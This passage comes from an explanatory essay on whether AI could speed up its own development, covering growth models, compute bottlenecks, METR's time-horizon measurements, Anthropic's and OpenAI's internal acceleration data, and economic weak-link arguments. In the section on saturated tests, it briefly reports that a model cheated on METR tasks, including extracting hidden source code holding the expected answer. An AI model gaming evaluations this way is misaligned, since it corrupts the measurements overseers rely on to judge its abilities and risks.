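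That lowest estimate comes from an experiment in which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and estimated how much each improved efficiency at different sizes. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that pay off mainly in large training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that helped at every size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Most of that decade's software progress may therefore have depended on companies buying more chips, which could not happen in a software loop with fixed compute.

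### When AI does only part of the research

The derivation assumed that AI does all the research. Until it does, the tasks that only people can do are weak links, which means they are necessary, nobody can speed them up, and they limit the whole process. Tadepalli's paper extends the theory to this stage and distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

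Suppose AI could do half of all research tasks and had unlimited compute. Human researchers would move to the other half. If more work on one task could not make up at all for less work on another, research would be at most twice as fast, however good the AI was at its half. Tadepalli assumes that it can to some extent, and takes a middle value for that extent from models of economic growth. Research could then speed up at most about sixfold when AI does half the tasks and about 370-fold when it does 90 per cent. The limit set by the tasks that still need people therefore rises quickly as AI takes over more of them.

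Tadepalli's condition for an explosion is that AI must both take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising the speed limit they impose and become efficient fast enough to supply the automated researchers. Efficiency gains alone would leave more and more AI labour waiting for people, while automating more tasks without efficiency gains would spread the same compute over more work. Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over human tasks from the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, assuming that the time people need for a task measures its difficulty.

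On the central estimates, each doubling of research input raises the human speed limit by about 3.5 doublings and efficiency by 1.07. The condition requires at least one doubling of each, so efficiency barely passes. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both parts of the condition held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency improved too slowly. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker.

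Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index of model ability. If each point made research about 15 per cent more productive, that would nearly double research output, which is roughly what a self-sustaining loop needs. Using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point, and they think the reports exaggerate. They also expect the gain per point to grow as models improve. On these estimates the present loop is not self-sustaining, but future ones could be.

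### Do experiments need more compute?

AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which use chips. The main objection to a software explosion is that a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would mostly wait for results. The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. The table illustrates this for a laboratory whose research labour grows a thousandfold while its compute stays the same, assuming that labour and compute counted equally at the start.

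| Elasticity of substitution *σ* | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (every idea needs a fixed amount of compute) | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 270-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* for AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In the simpler model, labour and compute replace each other easily, and an intelligence explosion is possible. The other model accounts for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, and its estimate of *σ* is close to zero. In that case, automated researchers would achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data on research compute and wages are limited, so the choice between the models depends on a judgement about how AI research works.

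Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. This is true of experiments at a fixed level of capability, but a developer in a race will use the freed compute to train a more capable model on the same chips. Testing an idea at that model's scale then takes as much compute as before, so the number of full-scale tests does not rise. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, under Whitfill and Wu's assumptions, efficiency gains alone do not remove the bottleneck.

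The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Sometimes they can, since scaling laws let developers forecast a large model's error from the errors of much smaller ones. But the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, brings large gains with plenty of training compute and fairly small gains with little, so a laboratory that could run only small tests might have underrated it. Better judgement could also save compute, because a researcher who chooses the right ten experiments out of a thousand candidates needs much less than one who has to run them all.

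Even a *σ* of 1, in the middle of the table, raises the threshold for an explosion considerably. Forethought models research effort as a product of cognitive and physical inputs and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7, labour's share of American research spending. If only the cognitive input grows, an explosion needs an *r* above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, where *r* is the return to all inputs together. Labour's share may be much lower in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put the threshold near 3.

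In most historical estimates of *r*, some of the progress counted as researchers' work was partly due to additional chips, because companies' staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year. Most of the central estimates in the earlier table fall below the higher thresholds, but this is not decisive. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already refers to cognitive input alone, so its threshold remains 1. AI might also take over some of the work that companies now do by spending on equipment, which would raise the weight on cognition.

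The finding that past software gains depended on scale can also be read in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only until it makes full use of the available compute, so progress on fixed chips would then stop no matter how many automated researchers worked on it. But they also suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. With a fixed supply, developers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, because no leading company has stopped buying chips.

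Fixed compute is also a simplifying assumption. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and the chips make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the software loop and this economic loop add up, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak on its own. The combined loops move only as fast as construction and financing allow. A company can also run the economic loop on its own revenue before AI visibly affects the wider economy.

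### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Philosophers have disputed a more ambitious form of the argument, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI that improves itself will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that this claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders make implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find, some stages of research will hold back the rest, and physical resources run out. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the things that produce it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in the playing strength of chess programs.

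The growth model already includes Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, which makes *β* larger than zero. An explosion requires only that *β* be smaller than *λ*. Computer chips are a standard example of an industry that needs ever more researchers to keep up its pace, yet Davidson and colleagues' figure of five doublings per doubling of research is far above the threshold of one. Thorstad's argument about ideas therefore shows that acceleration is not automatic, which is enough to rebut Good, but only measurement can show that *r* is below 1. His argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because the evidence on experiments and compute could still turn out to support it.

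His point about slow growth in intelligence matters less when the gains come from efficiency than when they come from capability. If a program does the same work with half the compute, its owner can run twice as many copies, even if no copy is more intelligent. For capability gains, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The true increase could be smaller or larger, and a small improvement in ability might be worth a great many extra copies. Tadepalli objects to treating the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

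A software loop might also stay fast but fall short of what the singularity hypothesis describes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, and AI can practise it quickly because a computer can check whether a program runs faster. AI might therefore get much better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work where results are hard to check. But a system searching for faster training methods might also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything else.

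## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

By most measures, AI models kept improving at a steady or rising pace through November 2026, and no broad test of ability shows them levelling off. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. An outside group judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the companies collected most of that evidence themselves, and it mostly covers work that a program can grade.

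### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure because a score of 70 per cent on an exam does not show what a model can do at work.

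METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, six times each, with tools for writing and running code, and a program marks the results. Finally it fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a logistic curve, which has the form

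*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *s* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *s* is 1 and *h* is four hours, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR times people who are new to the material, like freshly hired contractors. An employee who already knows the project would need less time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model could do half of the jobs that take that employee four hours.

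In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) published these values among others:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

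METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, so its later values differ somewhat.

The horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The last rate is a 17-fold rise in a year. A shrinking doubling time is acceleration in the strict sense, but the measure changed as well as the models. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

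A doubling of the time horizon may also represent a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks with methods from exam design, which estimate how hard each task is for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up since 2024.

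The growth of reinforcement learning may also explain the faster progress. While it used little compute, companies could multiply that amount every year without buying many more chips. Once it uses a large share of all compute, it can grow only about as fast as total compute. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

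Kwa and colleagues compared growth curves on data up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing, and without slowing a tiny change in the data would greatly shift the estimated ceiling.

### When a test is full

In January, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Little more than three months later, on 8 May, it added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This requires enough tasks that the model fails, and few remained. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

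Suppose the 31 long tasks are all the same length and *s* is 1. A model that completes 16 of them has a horizon about 1.07 times that length, and one that completes 19 has a horizon about 1.58 times as long as the tasks, so completing three more tasks raises the horizon by almost half.

When models reach the top score on a test, their ability is at least at the level of its hardest questions and may still be growing. High scores can also overstate a model's ability. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR's staff detected and scored cheating (METR, 2026). They found cheating more often than in any public model they had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

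*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports results from new tests. These include tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. Progress on some abilities still follows an exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. This is evidence against levelling off, but it does not refute the forecast of a slower pace, because progress can slow and still be exponential.

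### Two other yardsticks

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI finds a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025 with its own version of the index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference of about a sixth is small for two versions covering different periods.

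A point on this index has no natural size, unlike a minute or a joule. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one about every four months. The same progress looks like a straight line on the index and an exponential in METR's minutes, so whether AI progress is "accelerating" depends on the scale. A change of slope on one scale is better evidence of acceleration than the shape of the curve.

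OpenAI has also published a much older kind of measurement, how well its models predict text before any further training. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that this barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. During the flat period, scores on practical tests kept rising because OpenAI was improving its models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Someone who watched only prediction error in late 2025 might have concluded that the models had reached a bound on performance.

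The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text, and changing how models divide text into tokens can shift the figures. Even a real flat stretch in one input to ability is weak evidence of a ceiling when developers can work on another.

### Did Anthropic's progress double in speed?

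Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, in which it estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It did not find a sustained doubling in the speed of its overall progress.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, but the rest was still necessary and took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the other 74 per cent.

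METR then studied Anthropic's staffing, training compute, and test scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, between 12 August and 29 October. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

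The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

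| Estimate | Who measured it | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | published by Anthropic | at least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | published by Anthropic | about 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's index, with newer unreleased models | METR, on Anthropic's data | 1.9 times |
| The same kind of analysis with other companies' models included | METR | 1.4 times |
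| Informal staff polls, October | Anthropic employees | up to 12 times (individual work) |

The first three rows are successive estimates of roughly the same change, so they do not show the pace rising from month to month. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

The estimate calls for caution because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the tests (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look fast. The index may also exaggerate the improvement in practical work because its tasks are easy to check.

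Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because training compute is only one of the inputs a company buys, but it makes the 80 per cent figure harder to accept without seeing the data behind it.

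Outsiders cannot see most of that data because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis. His reason is sensible if the acceleration is real, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

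The public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and no lasting change of pace. Zvi points this out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading, and he regards the outcome as probably catastrophic if the trend continues. But in mid-November the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had equal scores on the Epoch index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. A company that had moved at twice its rivals' speed for a year should be well ahead, unless it started behind, its rivals sped up too, or its lead is in models it has not released.

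People's own impressions are also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. Employees who voted in a poll on the company's Slack thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called this very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and one person's speed is not the company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic risk report, faulting its staff survey for its sample size and question framing. Cunningham and colleagues relied on such reports when they concluded that the present loop is not self-sustaining. If engineers overstate how much AI helps them, that conclusion becomes stronger.

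Counting code does not settle how much AI speeds up research either. Kwa, writing for himself and not for METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's reported rise in code output. If half of a programmer's day goes to other work that is also needed, even infinitely fast coding only doubles output. A larger rise means either that the other work has also become faster or that people are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model, and a commenter described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

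If METR is right, Anthropic has moved to a higher rate of progress. In an intelligence explosion, AI would keep raising that rate, and comparing one year with the years before cannot show whether this is happening. Anthropic's staff and chips also grew over the same period, so the result doesn't show whether the returns to research exceed 1. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

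The result has affected Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What AI agents do inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. By its own figures in *Research acceleration*, agents working without help still failed most tasks of two to eight hours in October. They completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent.

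Success depends heavily on the type of work:

| Kind of task | Share agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least 23,000 dollars' worth. Agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5, according to iXBT. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that this growth in activity does not establish that science is moving faster.

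OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents produce as much as ten without, so agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. That is close to the estimates for Anthropic, but it is based on staff opinions about a hypothetical trade.

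Naam uses these records to argue that tests like METR's badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. The horizons estimated from test scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

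Differences between the tests explain part of the gap. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. METR bases its human completion times on people new to the work, and an expert might need as little as a tenth of that time. Company tasks are sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and an agent may fail because a tool broke.

The choice of success rate matters at least as much. The following table shows the result of fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures, treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks. It is only an illustration, because two points determine such a curve exactly, which leaves no way to check the fit, and the 80 per cent values lie far outside the measured range.

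| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (fitted) | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (fitted) | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The fitted horizon at 50 per cent success doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the horizon at 80 per cent success barely changes. Agents got much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, so the same records can support both optimists and sceptics.

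The success rate an AI agent needs depends on how closely people supervise it. An agent that succeeds half of the time is very useful if a researcher can check its work in a minute. An agent that works unsupervised through a chain of tasks needs to be far more reliable, because errors add up. Recursive self-improvement without people would consist of such chains, so Naam's 80 per cent success rate is, if anything, a lenient standard for it.

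His claim that the gap is growing is less certain. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder ones, a flat success rate could hide real progress. Testing this would require giving old and new models the same real tasks.

### Work that no program can mark

Research also requires deciding what is worth doing, and the evidence on this is more favourable to people. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two case studies in which agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can complete the engineering without completing the research.

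In its November assessment, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

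OpenAI's staff similarly told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Staff who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some staff who work on the initial training had developed solutions jointly with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he still had a better sense than the agent of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

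Slow progress on judgement would slow the whole loop only if judgement is a weak link. A company could partly compensate by having agents try many more ideas and keeping the ones that work, which takes compute. It could also look for ways to train judgement, but that is difficult because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). In the project's original fast scenario, from 2025, AI would by late 2026 complete software tasks that take a person months. Naam estimates that such tasks are more than a hundred times as long as the real tasks agents now complete reliably. Closing even a hundredfold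 gap would take nearly seven doublings, which is more than two years at one doubling every four months and much longer at the pace he sees in OpenAI's records.

Forecasts also differ because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | mid-2027 |
| The same | near-full automation of that research | plausibly end of 2027 |
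| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | artificial general intelligence | about three years (median) |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (even odds) |
| The same survey | machines can take over every occupation | 2116 (even odds) |

Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation, so his dates depend on the company's definition of "leading" the work, under which people remain in charge. In the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers about every human task, including physical ones. The answers differed by about 70 years depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations, though the two versions sound almost the same. It would be unwise to treat either date as precise, and the survey predates all the measurements of 2025 and 2026.

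Recent events have also gone against some of the cautious forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, but their calculation starts only once AI does all of the research. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI still speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

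## How far does intelligence help where physical work is needed?

Most of the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured work that people do at a computer. Weapons makers also have to build and test things, so the argument's second step, that intelligence multiplies every other capability, depends on how thinking combines with physical work. Where researchers have measured this, large gains in thinking have so far produced much smaller gains in finished output. Better thinking can also shorten the physical work, making it less of a limit, but nobody knows by how much.

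### Multipliers and weak links

Taken literally, a multiplier means

*output = intelligence × everything else*

where "everything else" covers laboratories, factories, materials and time. Doubling intelligence then doubles output, however much intelligence there already is. If this formula were right, the usefulness of intelligence would have no bound.

Economists often assume instead that tasks depend on each other. In the extreme case, output equals the smaller of the two inputs. A car factory with 100 engines and 60 gearboxes can finish 60 cars, and more engines won't help. A more general formula lets one input partly make up for the other:

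*output = [s I^ρ + (1 − s) X^ρ]^(1/ρ)*, with *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here *I* is thinking and *X* is everything else, both set to 1 at the start, and *s* is thinking's initial share of costs. The elasticity of substitution *σ* determines whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. When *σ* is below 1, the two inputs complement each other. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), bases its growth model on this case, in which every task is essential and even an infinite amount of some tasks gives a finite total output.

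Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) derive in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that output would rise by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)) if thinking became free and unlimited. The table gives this factor for two values of *s*.

| Elasticity *σ* | Most that output can rise if thinking is 50% of costs | If thinking is 90% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
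| 0.8 | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The ceiling depends so heavily on *σ* that two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions about AI. Even without a ceiling, returns can diminish, as in the earlier example of an AI laboratory with fixed compute.

Computers are the usual evidence for weak links. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The computer can solve a huge set of equations at once, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving.

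### A weapons programme, as an illustration

Suppose a state needs ten years to develop a new missile. If thinking takes a share *s* of that time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

*1 / (s/k + 1 − s)*

The shares and speeds in this table are assumed.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking is 10% of the work | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
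| 100 times faster | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Infinitely fast | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |

If a ten-year programme spends half its time on design and analysis and half on building and testing, infinitely fast design and analysis would cut it to five years. A tenfold speedup would achieve most of that gain, cutting the programme to five and a half years. If design and analysis took 90 per cent of the time, making them infinitely fast would cut the programme to one year.

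The example assumes that the steps happen one after another, but in a real programme, engineers design the next part while a workshop builds the previous one. Faster thinking saves no time when the designers would otherwise have been waiting for the workshop, so the true gain could be smaller.

### When thinking replaces physical work

The main objection to this calculation is that it assumes the amount of physical work is fixed. Engineers who understand a design better need fewer prototypes. If better analysis also halved the building and testing in the 50 per cent case, the programme would take two and a half years instead of ten. If it removed four-fifths of that work, the programme would take one year, the same as in the case where thinking was 90 per cent of the work.

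Computation has replaced some physical testing of nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. Its laboratories instead check their warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. But the simulations draw on records of more than a thousand earlier tests, and the laboratories use them mainly to maintain designs they had already tested. A state without such records could not simply copy the software and skip the testing, and it would still need to produce fissile material.

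Ingenuity can also find a way round a shortage, as it did when Ukraine's army ran short of artillery shells and turned to drones.

Economists disagree about how quickly such substitutions would add up. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data and found that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040, and 19 per cent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Three scenarios, including one where growth eventually explodes and one where people always do a few of the tasks, look much the same for 75 years. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as very preliminary, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had already taken over.

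Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them up. The model also cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), attributes the slow growth almost entirely to one assumption, an elasticity of 0.2, rather than to the assumed automation of about 2 per cent of tasks a year, and expects AI to be general enough to take over the remaining tasks much sooner.

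Coey's point about incentives fits history fairly well. Jones and Tonetti themselves estimate that essentially all the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Past growth came largely from removing weak links. But strong incentives do not guarantee success. Governments would have paid a great deal for a chemical rocket with much faster exhaust, but still do not have one.

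Present data also cannot settle how well thinking will replace physical work once thinking is abundant. In 2025 the economist Barnett argued that if remote and on-site work substitute for each other easily, a large supply of AI workers could increase total output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that an elasticity measured across today's economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. A restaurant can replace some waiters with an ordering app, but it does not follow that a restaurant made up entirely of apps could serve food.

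### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

The most detailed list of what holds intelligence back comes from an optimist, Dario Amodei. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks how much such a system would speed up science, and compares it to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. He names five things that could play the part of the planes:

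- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that being superintelligent would help them much, except to build a bigger accelerator sooner.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
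- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animal experiments, or build instruments to collect the missing data. He estimates that such AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit a hundred years of progress into one, because experiments and new equipment need a minimum number of rounds.

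A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people who never slept, yet he expects them to speed up discovery only roughly tenfold. He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI will probably help to build better AI, he writes, but this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine because other factors will limit its pace.

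Amodei uses the history of biology to argue that the gain could be as large as tenfold. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. These cases show that a lack of ideas sometimes limited progress. However, a discovery looks overdue only after someone has made it, and Amodei's examples leave out the good ideas that failed in the laboratory.

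Critics disagree over whether Amodei's list of bottlenecks is too optimistic or too cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) treats human imperfections, institutions and laws as bigger obstacles than Amodei does, and expects slower progress. A reader in an online discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks he is too cautious, and asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI would put more thought into them than civilisation has ever spent on any subject.

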